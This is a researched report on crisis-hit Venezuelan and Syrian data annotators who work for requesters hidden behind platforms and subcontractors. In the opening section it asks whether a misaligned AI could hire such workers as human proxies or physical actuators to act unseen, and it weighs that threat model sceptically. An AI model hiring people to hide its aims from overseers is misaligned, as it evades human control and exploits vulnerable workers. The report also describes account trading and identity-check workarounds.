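# Workers in Collapsed Economies and Remote Employers They Cannot Identify, Including AI Systems

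## How remote digital work reaches people in a collapsed economy

Remote digital work is paid work that people do over the internet, mostly for clients they never meet. It ranges from programming and translation to tasks that take a few seconds, such as drawing a box around a pedestrian in a photograph. Many of the small tasks are data annotation, which means labelling, sorting or rating images, text or sound so that developers can train or test AI systems. The work requires little more than a device and an internet connection, so people can turn to it when their economy collapses, meaning that output, wages or the currency have fallen so far that ordinary jobs no longer cover basic needs.

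An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, can post a job in this market and pay the worker, but it cannot carry a parcel across town or sign a lease in its own name. If people who badly need money ask fewer questions about who pays them, an AI system might be able to hire them for the things it cannot do itself. The worry is greatest with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It centres on crisis-hit workers, people who have lost their local ways of earning to economic collapse, war or displacement, whether they are still at home or abroad. Many of them know very little about their employers, but that alone doesn't show that they failed to ask.

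### From the requester to the money

A requester is the party that wants a task done and pays for it. Workers seldom learn the requester's name, because someone has chosen to withhold it. On Toloka, a task platform that then belonged to the Russian internet company Yandex, the name was visible. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024) describes how reporters used these names to identify two Russian companies, NTechLab and Tevian, that were training facial recognition software. One of the tasks was to draw boxes around bodies in a security-camera still of a girls' dance class. Both companies were key suppliers to Moscow's surveillance system. A worker who can see the requester's name can search for it, but finding out the purpose of the work may take more digging, since these tasks looked fairly innocuous.

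The work then goes through a platform, a website or app that passes tasks and payment between the two sides. The worker sees a listing with a nickname or brief description, a price, and often a non-disclosure agreement to sign on accepting the task. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project called "Spoofy Doo", on the Telus platform, that offered Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. Another project paid workers for photos and short videos of their own identity documents, at $25 for people in the United States, $9 for Brazilians and $7 for Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans. Dias could not find out who wanted the videos or where the documents would end up. The second project's U.S. rate shows that people in a rich country faced the same lack of information.

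The chain may also include one or more subcontractors. Some annotation companies pass parts of large projects to other firms when they lack the staff, according to *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study based on fieldwork at two such companies. Using public sources, Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries supplying data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research centre SOMO. The true number is probably higher, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

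At this link, the worker sees a brand, which may be several companies removed from the client. The journalists Arends and Cleary analysed thousands of job postings from Mindrift. Mindrift is a subsidiary of Toloka, which is now part of the Nebius group in the Netherlands, so there are three company names before any client's. An account of the Mindrift investigation published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, concludes that the opacity was "by design".

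The worker at the end of the chain handles only a small piece of a project. *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (Pulitzer Center, 2026) describes a Somali refugee, called Ismail in the report, who transcribed audio for the Australian data company Appen while living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in north-west Kenya. The clips came in no order, with a couple of minutes from a market followed by a couple of minutes about security in a city. The platform hid even the project manager's name, and Ismail and his friends could not work out together what the transcripts were for. The reporters found that Appen had held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, two of which mentioned Somali, but they could not establish whether Ismail's clips were connected to them. A former Appen employee who managed Somali teams had also failed to get answers about one project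 that troubled him. Workers on other platforms have also been unaware of what their work was for. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) writes that she contributed to military intelligence without knowing it after joining Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2015.

Workers could learn more about their employers by comparing notes, but non-disclosure agreements make this harder. Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* describes agreements that bar people from discussing their jobs even with therapists or relatives. Workers form online groups anyway. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which draws on 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews from Venezuela, reports that members used such groups to find suitable tasks and understand what clients wanted. They use this checking to get tasks right and earn more, and the client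 can stay anonymous throughout.

Identity checks mostly apply to workers, not requesters. A worker has to pass a know-your-customer check, in which a platform or payment firm confirms that an account holder is who he or she claims to be. The worker cannot run the same check on the requester because he or she has no name to start from. Platforms may also be wrong about who is doing the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters joined a WhatsApp group whose organiser claimed to have verified accounts, ready for use, on the annotation platform Outlier.

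In the last step, the worker is paid through the platform, so the requester's name need not appear anywhere. In a country with financial restrictions, the worker must then convert the online balance into money that local shops accept. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) traces Venezuelan earnings through several layers of intermediaries, including formal companies, individual brokers and black-market dealers. A worker who collects local currency from a broker learns nothing from the transfer about who commissioned the task.

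### Why collapse brings people in

Remote digital work attracts people in a collapsed economy mostly because pay in dollars is worth more local money as the currency falls. Global platforms pay mainly in US dollars, according to slides that accompany the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, a 2023 study of online gig work, while workers pay for food and rent largely in local money. In the second week of 2014, one dollar cost about 33 rubles, and a year later it cost about 63, so pay for the same $20 job rose from about 660 rubles to 1,260.

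*The Ruble Collapse in an Online Marketplace* (Horton, 2021) used the ruble's fall as a natural experiment. It compared Russians on a large dollar-paying freelance marketplace with workers from eight countries whose currencies had moved relatively little. The number of Russians applying for jobs each week more than tripled. Each 10 per cent rise in the ruble price of a dollar went with a 14 per cent rise in applications from Russia, but it raised the hours of Russians who were already active by only about 1.6 per cent. Most of the extra labour came from newcomers. Newcomers might be worse at telling a good client from a bad one, but this is a guess that Horton's study of labour supply did not test.

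He also found no sign that employers responded by posting more jobs suited to Russians, and Russian wages barely moved. An influx of workers does not by itself attract employers looking for them, at least when the newcomers are a small part of the market. Russians went from 1.4 to 2.4 per cent of hired workers.

The Russian workers in Horton's study saw their currency lose half its value, which is less severe than an economic collapse. They were mainly software developers, could move their earnings to a local bank cheaply, and still had an ordinary labour market to fall back on. The study convincingly shows the direction of the effect, but it offers little evidence of its size in a worse crisis. The incentive can be much larger. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) reports that Venezuelan data annotators averaged around $20 a week when, by their own account, the minimum wage was around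 $1 a month.

Dollar pay still differs between countries. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues, 2021) found that remote wages rise with the GDP per head of the worker's country, and that differences in occupation and in workers' observable characteristics do not explain the pattern. Part of the explanation is what economists call the outside option, which is what a worker would earn or live on if he or she refused the job. Economic collapse lowers it, so an offer that looks miserable from abroad can be the best one available.

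When an economy collapses, people lose their jobs sooner than they lose the education and computers they need for remote work. Before its crisis, Venezuela had run successful campaigns to give young people computers and spread digital literacy, and its workers began to arrive on international platforms in large numbers around 2017. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 911 data workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela that found high levels of education alongside widespread hardship. Equipment eventually wears out, and the paper also describes Venezuelans working on outdated devices through power cuts and slow connections. Those who lose their connection altogether drop out of this market, so the people who reach it are not a cross-section of the worst off.

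### How many people do this work

Nobody has a firm count of online gig workers, because labour force surveys seldom ask about online gigs and platforms rarely publish detailed data. *Working Without Borders* (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million worldwide, or 4.4 to 12.5 per cent of the global labour force. The low and high figures come from two methods that count different things.

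For the low estimate, the team listed 545 platforms and found published numbers of registered workers for about 60 per cent of them. They used a machine learning model to predict the rest from web traffic. The average worker is registered on 1.83 platforms, so the team divided the total by that number to get 154 million people. They separately estimated that an average of 1.19 people work through each account. Many of the 154 million do little or no platform work. The study gives the number of active workers as 52 million in one place and 60 million in another.

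For its upper estimate, the team surveyed internet users in 17 low- and middle-income countries in the summer of 2022. The key question was whether they had done any short online job found through a website or app in the previous 12 months. Of the 7,015 people who finished the survey, 956 were online gig workers. The team scaled the results to each country's internet-using population and then to whole regions, using each country's share of traffic to gig platforms. Adding an estimate for North America from older studies gave a total of 435 million online gig workers.

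One figure counts people registered on known platforms, and the other counts anyone who took at least one gig in a year. China widens the gap because the traffic data largely miss it; without China, the survey total falls to 283 million. The survey is also least reliable for occasional workers. The team compared its results for Vietnam and the Philippines with estimates built from Vietnam's labour force survey. The numbers for people who rely heavily on gigs agreed to within about 20 per cent, but with occasional workers included, the team's numbers were more than four times as high.

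Both totals include designers and programmers as well as annotators, and neither counts crisis-hit workers separately. They are rough estimates of the whole market, so quoting 435 million as the number of people a hidden employer could exploit misuses the figure.

### Three claims to keep apart

Three claims are easy to run together:

- Collapse increases the supply of workers.
- Hardship reduces scrutiny, the effort a worker makes to find out who the employer is and what the work is for.
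- A misaligned AI could exploit both.

The claim about supply is in decent shape. Horton's experiment supports it directly, and the Venezuelan influx fits it.

The claim about scrutiny is much harder to establish, because the chain described above keeps workers ignorant whether or not they are curious. Opacity means the work is designed to hide the requester or the purpose however hard the worker looks. Ismail was about as crisis-hit as a worker can be, and he still asked. Other workers have doubts and go ahead. *Where does AI come from?* describes Venezuelans who sell sets of selfies for face recognition datasets at $3 to $5 a set and worry about what else somebody might do with their faces. An outsider who knows only that these people work for strangers cannot tell whether they asked, had doubts and took the money anyway, or never wondered. If opacity is the main problem, disclosure would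 help, and a better-off workforce would stay just as ignorant without it. If hardship is the main problem, a name on the listing might change very little, since whether checking is worth a worker's time depends partly on whether he or she can afford to act on the answer.

The claim about misaligned AI relies on two terms from writing on AI risk for roles that a person might fill for an AI system, though workers would presumably call both odd jobs. A human proxy lends the system, or any hidden employer, a name, account, voice or legal standing. For example, a proxy might book a village hall in her own name for a quiz night that an AI agent is organising. A physical actuator, named after the part of a machine that moves things, carries out physical tasks for a system that has no body, such as walking to a shop and photographing the opening hours on the door.

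Cases of crisis-hit people working for unknown employers are evidence about how many people will take such work and how closely they check who it is for. They cannot settle the claim about misaligned AI, because the hidden employers so far have been companies, governments and criminals. Marketplaces where AI agents hire people make the hiring step easier to picture, but the system would also need goals worth hiding, money it can spend, and a step in its plan that software cannot do. It would also need a reason to prefer crisis-hit workers to anyone else with a phone, which is the condition most often skipped. If platforms hide the requester from everybody, as they did from the Americans who were offered $25 to film their identity documents, a misaligned AI does not need desperate people to stay hidden, though hiring them would give it lower wages and a larger pool of applicants. Workers'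 hardship would help the AI go unnoticed only where better-off workers would have looked into the employer, found something, and turned the job down.

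## Venezuelan data annotators

Oil brought in 99 per cent of Venezuela's export earnings, so the economy collapsed after oil prices dropped in mid-2014. Corruption, authoritarian government and foreign sanctions worsened the collapse. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024), a study of how Venezuelan data workers receive their pay, cites official figures that put inflation at 130,000 per cent by 2018. Enrique, one of the workers in the study, said that in 2021 his wife earned about seven million bolivars a month, when a bag of maize flour cost nearly three million.

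While Venezuelans were losing their wages, German carmakers such as Volkswagen and BMW were investing billions in self-driving cars because they feared losing business to Tesla and Uber. To train the cars' software, people had to mark the objects in every frame of hours of video. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) reports that carmakers entered the annotation market in 2017 wanting at least 99 per cent accuracy. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a general-purpose platform, could not guarantee that, so the carmakers turned to specialised platforms. Those platforms needed many careful workers at low pay, and educated Venezuelans needed dollars. Florian Alexander Schmidt, a professor in Dresden who studies the data-labelling industry, called the timing "like a freak coincidence".

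The best-known figures on the case come from Schmidt, who estimated that by mid-2018, 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two annotation platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up 75 per cent of each platform's workforce. He had first noticed Venezuela in web-traffic rankings. In Hendrix's *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), a podcast interview, Posada recalls Schmidt telling colleagues that a lot of traffic was coming from Venezuela and that nobody knew why.

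Posada found that one worker might run several accounts while several others shared one, so registrations do not show how many people did the work. The 75 per cent figure covers only two platforms. Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* applies it to Scale AI in 2018, but Scale did not move into Venezuela until 2019.

### Scale AI and Remotasks Plus

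Scale AI is an American company, founded in 2016, that sells labelled data to carmakers and AI developers. It finds its annotators through a platform called Remotasks, which first recruited in the Philippines and Kenya. In 2019 Scale followed its competitors into Venezuela. Its executives wanted to make the country a hub for their most labour-intensive lidar work, in which annotators pick out objects in the three-dimensional scans that a car's laser sensor produces. Scale advertised heavily on social media and handed out referral codes. Later that year Uber bought Mighty AI, the company behind Spare5, and restricted access to the platform. Many Spare5 annotators moved to Remotasks.

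Early in 2020 Scale invited Venezuelans to join a programme called Remotasks Plus, which promised training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. The company presented it as a way to help people through a historic hardship. The pandemic began within a month and pushed up membership. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, analyses data that Remotasks supplied on the hours, quality scores, bonuses and pay of every Venezuelan participant between March 2020 and April 2021. The workforce grew steadily throughout 2020, and for many people a sideline became their main income. A small number of contributors did most of the work.

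Earnings varied widely. A Scale executive told MIT Technology Review that Remotasks workers in Venezuela averaged a little over 90 cents an hour. The magazine's reporter in Venezuela made 11 cents in two hours, including time spent on a tutorial. A data labeller in Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) said he could earn in a day what others earned in a month, then about $30.

Members of Remotasks Plus soon noticed that the platform was undercounting their hours. A few months in, Scale stopped paying for anything beyond 60 hours a week. It cut bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme in April, telling workers on the chat service Discord that it had been an experiment and was now over. Many workers say they never got their last payment. One showed reporters the record of an eight-month dispute, which a support agent marked as resolved without paying her. Scale said its records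 showed no outstanding payments.

An outsider cannot determine from the company's data who is right about that worker's money, but the data do support the broader complaint. Posada and colleagues found that the platform used unclear criteria to award bonuses, impose sanctions and add hours, and they name worsening conditions as one reason participation fell in 2021. This evidence is better than most of what came before, because earlier claims about irregular pay on such platforms relied largely on anecdote.

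These workers knew which company they were in dispute with, but knowing helped them little. The Venezuelan with the eight-month dispute could turn only to customer service. In the United States, by contrast, Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Scale and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they had broken the law. A San Francisco judge had yet to rule on final approval in mid-November 2026.

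### Was it poverty and good infrastructure?

Schmidt attributes the Venezuelan workforce to "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure". The evidence for the infrastructure is strong. The government subsidised electricity and internet access and ran schemes to give young people computers. Posada's *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026) describes a family who came home from Colombia after the pandemic destroyed both parents' livelihoods there. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on Hive using an old school laptop and eventually earned 18 cents. His father, Rogelio, a computer science teacher, joined in and made just over $2 on his first day. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who has worked for Appen for about a decade, also started on a laptop from one of these schemes, while studying oil and gas engineering.

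Education is probably a third factor. Over half of the Venezuelan workers in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* had a university degree, often in engineering or computing. For three quarters of them, data work was the main source of income.

Poverty only partly explains why Venezuelans became data annotators. A platform can build a large annotation workforce without an economic collapse. Scale began in the Philippines and Kenya, which had low wages, good English and a history of outsourcing. Venezuela's collapse made skilled people available very cheaply and quickly. They also stayed at their computers because rising crime had trapped many people indoors even before the pandemic, and because they needed a way to receive dollars.

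Requesters cared about more than cheap labour. *Where does AI come from?* describes a platform that let Venezuelans see only 10 per cent of the tasks in its international projects, partly to diversify its pool of workers and partly because of complaints that Venezuelan work was unsatisfactory. Some workers wrote scripts to get round the quota or used software to disguise their location.

Schmidt picked Venezuela because its traffic was so unusual, then tried to explain why. A proper test of his explanation would also need to include poor, well-connected countries where no such workforce appeared.

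He also predicted that, as crises moved around, another country would quite likely take Venezuela's place. By 2022 this looked partly right. Scale had run virtual training camps across Asia, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabic-speaking countries, and Venezuela's share of Remotasks logins was falling. The company was also advertising in Kenya and holding camps in Nairobi. But Kenya was one of the places where Scale had started, and it had not recently suffered a collapse as severe as Venezuela's. In March 2024 Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan as well.

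Since Schmidt's forecast, companies that once mainly wanted boxes drawn around cars have started to look for workers with medical and legal credentials. Infobae, summarising an essay by Posada, reports that Scale's newer platform, Outlier, advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors to evaluate AI answers, and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Schmidt was right that the platforms would move on, but new economic crises do not seem to have determined where they went, and no later country appears to have dominated a platform the way Venezuela did in 2018.

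### What a worker could see

When Fuentes opened Appen, she saw a queue of tasks. Each had a title, an anonymised client ID, the number of units in the job and the price per unit, usually a few cents. The instructions were sometimes clear and sometimes missing. One task showed a satellite image of dense forest with a key reading "tree" and "not trees". The system rejected every answer she tried. She had nobody to ask, but came to believe the client wanted thousands of trees outlined one by one.

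Workers could often guess the industry behind a task, since labelling cars on a street suggests self-driving vehicles. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* reports that many Venezuelan workers understood how their work served AI development, but Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), on Posada's fieldwork, says that most did not know who they were working for or to what end. Both can be true if workers understood the general purpose but did not know the particular customer or product. The best-paid task that Rogelio's family ever found involved labelling objects in apartments filmed from ground level, and its name, "Beast Mode", did not indicate who wanted the labels or whose homes they were.

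Workers could sometimes identify the client from the task material, but they could not safely name it in public. Fuentes showed reporters from MIT Technology Review a content moderation test that used videos from a social media platform. The magazine withheld the platform's name because an Appen spokesperson said the company could punish Fuentes if its client's name appeared in the story.

Asking awkward questions could also be risky. Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer, says Remotasks Plus threw him out for being too vocal about falling pay and growing workloads. Scale says it investigates complaints and may revoke access for poor performance, fraud or spam. Huggines had not been asking who the clients were, but other workers could reasonably have concluded that it was safer neither to complain nor to ask.

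*Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere* (Torres, 2024) reports that workers usually accept a platform's terms of use without reading them, although those terms let clients reject finished work unilaterally. This is only weak evidence that workers check very little, because a platform's general terms are unlikely to name the requester, and a worker who did read them could not have negotiated anything.

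### Getting paid and buying a way in

Posada's payment study examines most closely how workers received their pay. He interviewed 38 data workers between February and August 2021 (the paper's introduction says 36) and spoke to four of them again in November 2022. They worked on three platforms, which he gave the pseudonyms Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub. Platforms keep their workers' details confidential, so he found people through open groups on Facebook, Discord, Reddit and WhatsApp, then asked them to introduce others. This was a sensible way to reach a hidden population, but it would have missed workers who belonged to no group and knew no colleagues.

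Two of the platforms paid through PayPal. Tasksource used AirTM, a Mexican service that credits users with its own digital dollars, which they then trade with other users. Most workers then exchanged their balances for bolivars through a broker. They paid fees at each step. PayPal's fee could exceed 5 per cent on a $100 transfer, and AirTM charged 1.25 per cent. Some workers moved their pay to cheaper electronic wallets, where they could also hold cryptocurrencies or Tether, a stablecoin. Stablecoins are digital currencies that are pegged to ordinary ones and that people can send without a bank.

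To verify workers' identities, the payment company AirTM matched a selfie against an official document, and PayPal asked for an identity document or a credit card. Families found ways around these know-your-customer checks. Andrés, one of Posada's interviewees, had no passport, so his cousin helped him set up a wallet in the cousin's name, which meant the payment company had verified the cousin while Andrés earned the money.

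Workers also bought and sold work accounts. Appen sorted its accounts into four levels, and newcomers had to do well on low-level tasks before they could see the others. As more people joined, the low-level tasks almost vanished. MIT Technology Review reports that newcomers could then get work only by buying an established account on an underground market, which Appen might shut down if it discovered the sale. Appen says it has since dropped the levels. Posada found a similar trade in Clickrating accounts, which cost a few dollars if the buyer trusted the seller.

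People who sell or lend an account act as human proxies in a small way. In the cases Posada and the magazine describe, another worker looking for tasks used the account. But other kinds of buyers could also acquire established accounts, and a seller who has been paid has little reason to find out how the account is used.

### Checking the pay or checking the client

Venezuelan annotators shared a lot of information with one another. Fuentes joined Appen because friends told her that "this one actually pays". She later belonged to Telegram and Discord groups that traded strategies and tools, including a browser extension that sounded an alarm when a new task appeared. She kept it on at night. Members of one group discovered that Appen was sending them different tasks and that anyone with the link to a task could claim it, so they began posting links for one another.

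Posada found groups that translated instructions, wrote guides and recommended trustworthy currency brokers. Some private groups charged a small fee and verified the identity of new members, although workers knew the client who gave them tasks only by a number. Workers were careful with one another because they worried constantly about fraud, and some had heard stories of colleagues being forced to pay protection money.

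*Uninvited Protagonists* (Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025) combined survey data with in-depth interviews among Spanish-speaking data workers in Latin America, focusing on Venezuela. It found that workers drew support from close local ties, looser online ties and ties that mixed the two. They used this support mostly to cope with the platforms and change conditions in their favour, and less often for open resistance.

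Other evidence suggests that this solidarity was far from universal. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) surveyed 100 crowdworkers in 16 countries, who felt isolated from their peers and resisted collaboration. Part of the difference may come from recruitment, since researchers who recruit through online groups reach people who already use them. Venezuela may also be unusual. *Where does AI come from?* found Venezuelan workers less socially isolated and more dependent on platform work than those in any other Latin American country it studied.

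Nearly all the information workers gathered was about pay. When Rogelio made his first $2, he moved it to PayPal to see whether it was real. Fuentes's group tracked the IDs of clients to avoid, because some clients graded so harshly that they could get a worker suspended, and a suspended worker lost any earnings still in the account. This had happened to nearly every member of the group. Fuentes once lost her account over "dishonest answers" and spent months getting it back, even though Appen agreed the accusation was an administrative error.

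That list of client IDs serves as a reputation system for employers whose names nobody knows. It works well for that purpose, but a requester that paid on time and graded fairly would stay off the list regardless of how it used the labels.

The workers may have cared what the labels were for, but they could not look up the clients. By comparing experiences, they could find out which client IDs led to suspensions, but not whose IDs they were. Kauffman, working in the United States, also saw no reason to look into one of her requesters until its tasks began to trouble her. Mechanical Turk showed her the requester's name, GeoHIVE, which she and other workers searched for and traced to its parent company. An Appen worker with the same doubts would have had only an ID number to search for. The Venezuelan evidence therefore shows that people put a lot of effort into checking whether a job was worth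 doing, but not how many would have looked up the client if they could.

### After the tasks dried up

Fuentes moved to Colombia in 2019, and for a while she averaged $70 a week on Appen. By 2022 she earned only $6 to $8 some weeks, less than the $10 she needed to withdraw her money. Then a good task would appear and she would make $300 in a few hours. She stopped going for walks on weekdays after missing a task worth $100.

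By 2025 Fuentes was racing thousands of other workers for tasks that paid between 5 and 25 cents. Rest of World reported that generative AI had made such jobs scarce and badly paid, and that workers had little choice but to find ways to compete with AI or give up. A passage of the report reposted as *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025) quotes her as saying that days, weeks or even months could go by without a task.

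Conditions inside Venezuela are harder to establish. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Venezuela*, a commentary written after the United States captured President Nicolás Maduro, says that even these jobs are now hard to find there and gives the minimum wage as $1.48 a month. Its account of the industry relies on *Empire of AI* by the journalist Karen Hao, who was also one of the reporters on the MIT Technology Review article. Fuentes is the main witness in that article and the Rest of World report, and she has told her own story through Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers document their working lives. Her account is detailed and consistent, but she has lived in Colombia for years. Posada's interviews and the Remotasks data also show work declining in 2021, but how far it has declined since then is much less certain.

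Other parts of the market have grown. The hiring company Deel says that AI-training roles on its platform in Latin America rose by 283 per cent in a year, according to Infobae's *Más de 1.000 dólares pagan a humanos al mes para entrenar robots* (2026). Average pay ranged from about $10 an hour in Colombia to about $20 in Argentina. The figures are Deel's own, and the company says the growth began from a low base. Some Venezuelan engineers, particularly those who have moved to Colombia, might be well qualified for the new jobs, but an annotator who used Google Translate to read the instructions might not be.

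Most of the individual stories end less happily. When Rogelio's family could no longer reach Hive's minimum payout of $5 a week, they had to look for other support. Fuentes kept waiting for tasks. Others had already bought accounts or disguised their location to get work that the platforms were sending elsewhere. Workers used these tactics to keep the old job, so they are little evidence of what people do after losing it.

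People with these skills can also find murkier paid work online. Tubaro and colleagues note that click farms in Latin America pay people to put fake content on social media, where the line between informal and illegal work is blurred. elDiarioAR's *La oscura realidad de los chats sexuales con la IA* describes workers who earn 5 cents a message for playing invented characters on dating sites. Its headline mentions Venezuela, but the first-hand account comes from Michael Geoffrey Asia, who did the job in Nairobi. Fuentes also appears in the article, but talks about data work in general. The article is not evidence that Venezuelan annotators have moved into deception, and no study seems to have followed a group of them from their last regular tasks to whatever they did next.

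A new employer could easily reach many of these workers, whatever they do now. They have wallets that can receive dollars, and they belong to groups that spread word of a paying job within seconds. Fuentes, whose WhatsApp group is called "Task Hunters", runs to the computer when her phone buzzes with an alert.

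## Syrian data workers at home and in exile

Syrians have had a harder time joining global platforms than Venezuelans, who could sign up from home with subsidised electricity and internet. Inside Syria, power was scarce and sanctions had cut the country off from international banking, while refugees in Lebanon could not open bank accounts. The best-documented Syrian data workers therefore relied on an organisation that trained them, found clients and moved the money.

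That organisation, Humans in the Loop, started in Sofia in 2017 and consists of a company and a charitable foundation. It practises impact sourcing, which means deliberately giving outsourced work to disadvantaged people. The main independent evidence about it comes from Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) gave it 6 points out of 10 and reported an average of about 125 active workers per quarter, most of them in Syria.

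### How the company found, trained and paid people

In Bulgaria, Humans in the Loop used a points system to decide who got new projects first. According to its *Impact report 2019*, an asylum seeker living in a camp scored four points and a citizen scored one. An unemployed person scored four and somebody with a full-time job scored one. Women got one extra point, and all workers got one for each dependent relative. Because the company favoured people in hardship, the make-up of its workforce is weak evidence of who would have sought the work unprompted. The company also ran courses in English, computer skills and graphic design, which 88 people completed in 2019.

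Elsewhere, Humans in the Loop worked through local partners. In late 2019 it partnered with the Roia Foundation, a non-profit that operates in Syria and Turkey. Roia's trainees began with a pilot and an unpaid project labelling satellite images for a space centre in the United Arab Emirates. *Scaling our impact*, published by Humans in the Loop, reports that Roia's centres in Syria provided electricity, internet and computers, and that 166 people got work through the partnership in 2020. They included displaced people and locals from Aleppo, Raqqa and Idlib. In Lebanon, another partner, Techfugees, trained more than 25 refugees in three days. Humans in the Loop's *An exciting announcement* describes their first paid jobs, which included labelling Arabic newspaper headlines and recording phrases for virtual assistants.

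The company usually paid for each image or other unit, at a price meant to guarantee a minimum hourly rate. That rate was €3 in 2019, when the company put the Syrian minimum wage at €1.22 an hour, and €4 by 2024. One worker told the Fairwork researchers that transaction fees and other deductions had reduced a payment of about €4.23 to €3. When the company began asking workers what they had received, it found that people in some locations could be losing up to 40 per cent of their pay. In March 2025 it barred partners from deducting more than 10 per cent for fees and raised the minimum hourly rate to about €5.

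A decent hourly rate does not help workers much if they get too few hours. Humans in the Loop's *2025 Social Impact Report* gives average annual earnings of €1,421 across all its locations and a minimum rate of €4.80 an hour. At that rate, the average annotator had about six hours of paid work a week.

### Fatma's satellite images

Fatma was 17 when she fled Aleppo with her family. Her parents paid smugglers about €9,000 to take the seven of them to Finland. Six months later, Finland deported them to Bulgaria, where the authorities had first taken their fingerprints. In *I hope this isn't for weapons*, the sociologist Miceli (2024) describes meeting Fatma during fieldwork in Sofia in June 2019. Fatma was 21 and living in a refugee camp, where she helped her father in the hairdressing salon. She also worked part-time for a data-labelling company that had recruited her at the camp. Miceli does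 not name the company, but the details fit Humans in the Loop.

Fatma was doing semantic segmentation on satellite images, dividing each one into regions and labelling every pixel. She had to separate trees from bushes, and cars from people, roads and buildings. Miceli asked whether the images could be of Syria. Fatma said the architecture and vehicles looked familiar, then whispered, "I hope this isn't for weapons."

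Fatma's manager, who knew more, told Miceli that the client was a central European firm developing autonomous piloting systems for air transport. She also said their company had rejected projects to train AI for weapons, partly because they clashed with its work with conflict-affected people and partly as a kind of boycott. The client's website matched her description but also listed drones, including for surveillance, among the technology's uses. The manager may have been truthful, and Fatma may still have had reason to worry, because software that can tell a road from a roof is useful in both air taxis and surveillance drones.

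In a later piece, *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli writes of Syrian refugees in Bulgaria labelling satellite imagery "for drones and swarm technologies". Her 2024 article is more cautious and safer to rely on. In it, the manager's account and the website support only a possible link between Fatma's labels and drones.

Fatma cared what the images were for, but the evidence on her screen gave her only a suspicion. To learn more, she would have needed the client's name, its website, and some way of finding out which product her labels would train. Language could also be an obstacle, since most annotators at the small Sofia company in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, which employed only refugees and migrants from the Middle East, had low to medium English. Fatma's ignorance doesn't show a lack of effort, because even Miceli, who spoke to the manager and checked the website, could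 not be certain what the images were for.

The case is limited evidence of scrutiny. Fatma voiced her fear only after Miceli asked about Syria, and Miceli does not say whether Fatma had ever asked her manager the question. The article also does not show what she would have done with an answer.

Workers inside Syria were more explicit about what they wanted. In 2021 Miceli ran a three-day pilot workshop with fifteen of them. They worried about the privacy of the people in the data and the mental strain of handling violent material. They wanted a mandatory clause in which requesters disclose the intended uses of the data. Because these workers lived in a country at war, their request is good evidence that hardship does not stop people from caring about the purpose of their work.

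The workshop is weaker evidence about what the workers would do if they learned something they disliked. It had only fifteen participants, and Miceli had designed it partly to draw out their concerns. A worker also gives up much less by asking for disclosure than by turning down a job. In *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues studied annotation companies in Sofia and Buenos Aires through interviews and workshops. Participants wanted documents that would inform workers about tasks, teams and payment and carry workers' feedback to the requester. Like the Venezuelans, these workers cared about pay and clear instructions.

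### When the company asks the questions

Humans in the Loop does some of the vetting of clients for its workers. Alyanak and colleagues report that it bars projects for military and defence companies, and for developers of weapons or other technology meant to injure people. It can enforce such a rule more easily than an annotator can, because it can question a client before signing a contract. It also says it has served more than 120 AI companies, so refusing one is unlikely to ruin it, while an annotator who refuses a project may lose a month's income.

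But workers then have to accept the company's judgement about which uses are acceptable. The same Fairwork assessment lists smart-city surveillance and facial recognition among the applications that Humans in the Loop's work has contributed to. A refugee might object to helping build either, even though neither is a weapon. Diana, another Syrian asylum seeker, sat next to Fatma and labelled pictures of people by race, age and gender.

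Workers also receive little of the information the company bases its decisions on. They now sign a form at the start of each project that covers pay, duration, quality targets, data security and how to complain. The contents that Alyanak and colleagues list don't include the client's name or the intended use, so workers may have no way to trace the client. Clients can trace who made their labels, because Humans in the Loop offers them "full annotator provenance" on request, according to its *About us* page.

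When Fairwork began its research in 2024, a worker who withdrew from a project after declaring herself available could receive a "strike", and three strikes meant no offers for six months. The company has since made exceptions for documented emergencies such as illness or caring duties. It says that workers have a right to withdraw, but the exceptions named in Fairwork's assessment do not include a moral objection to the client.

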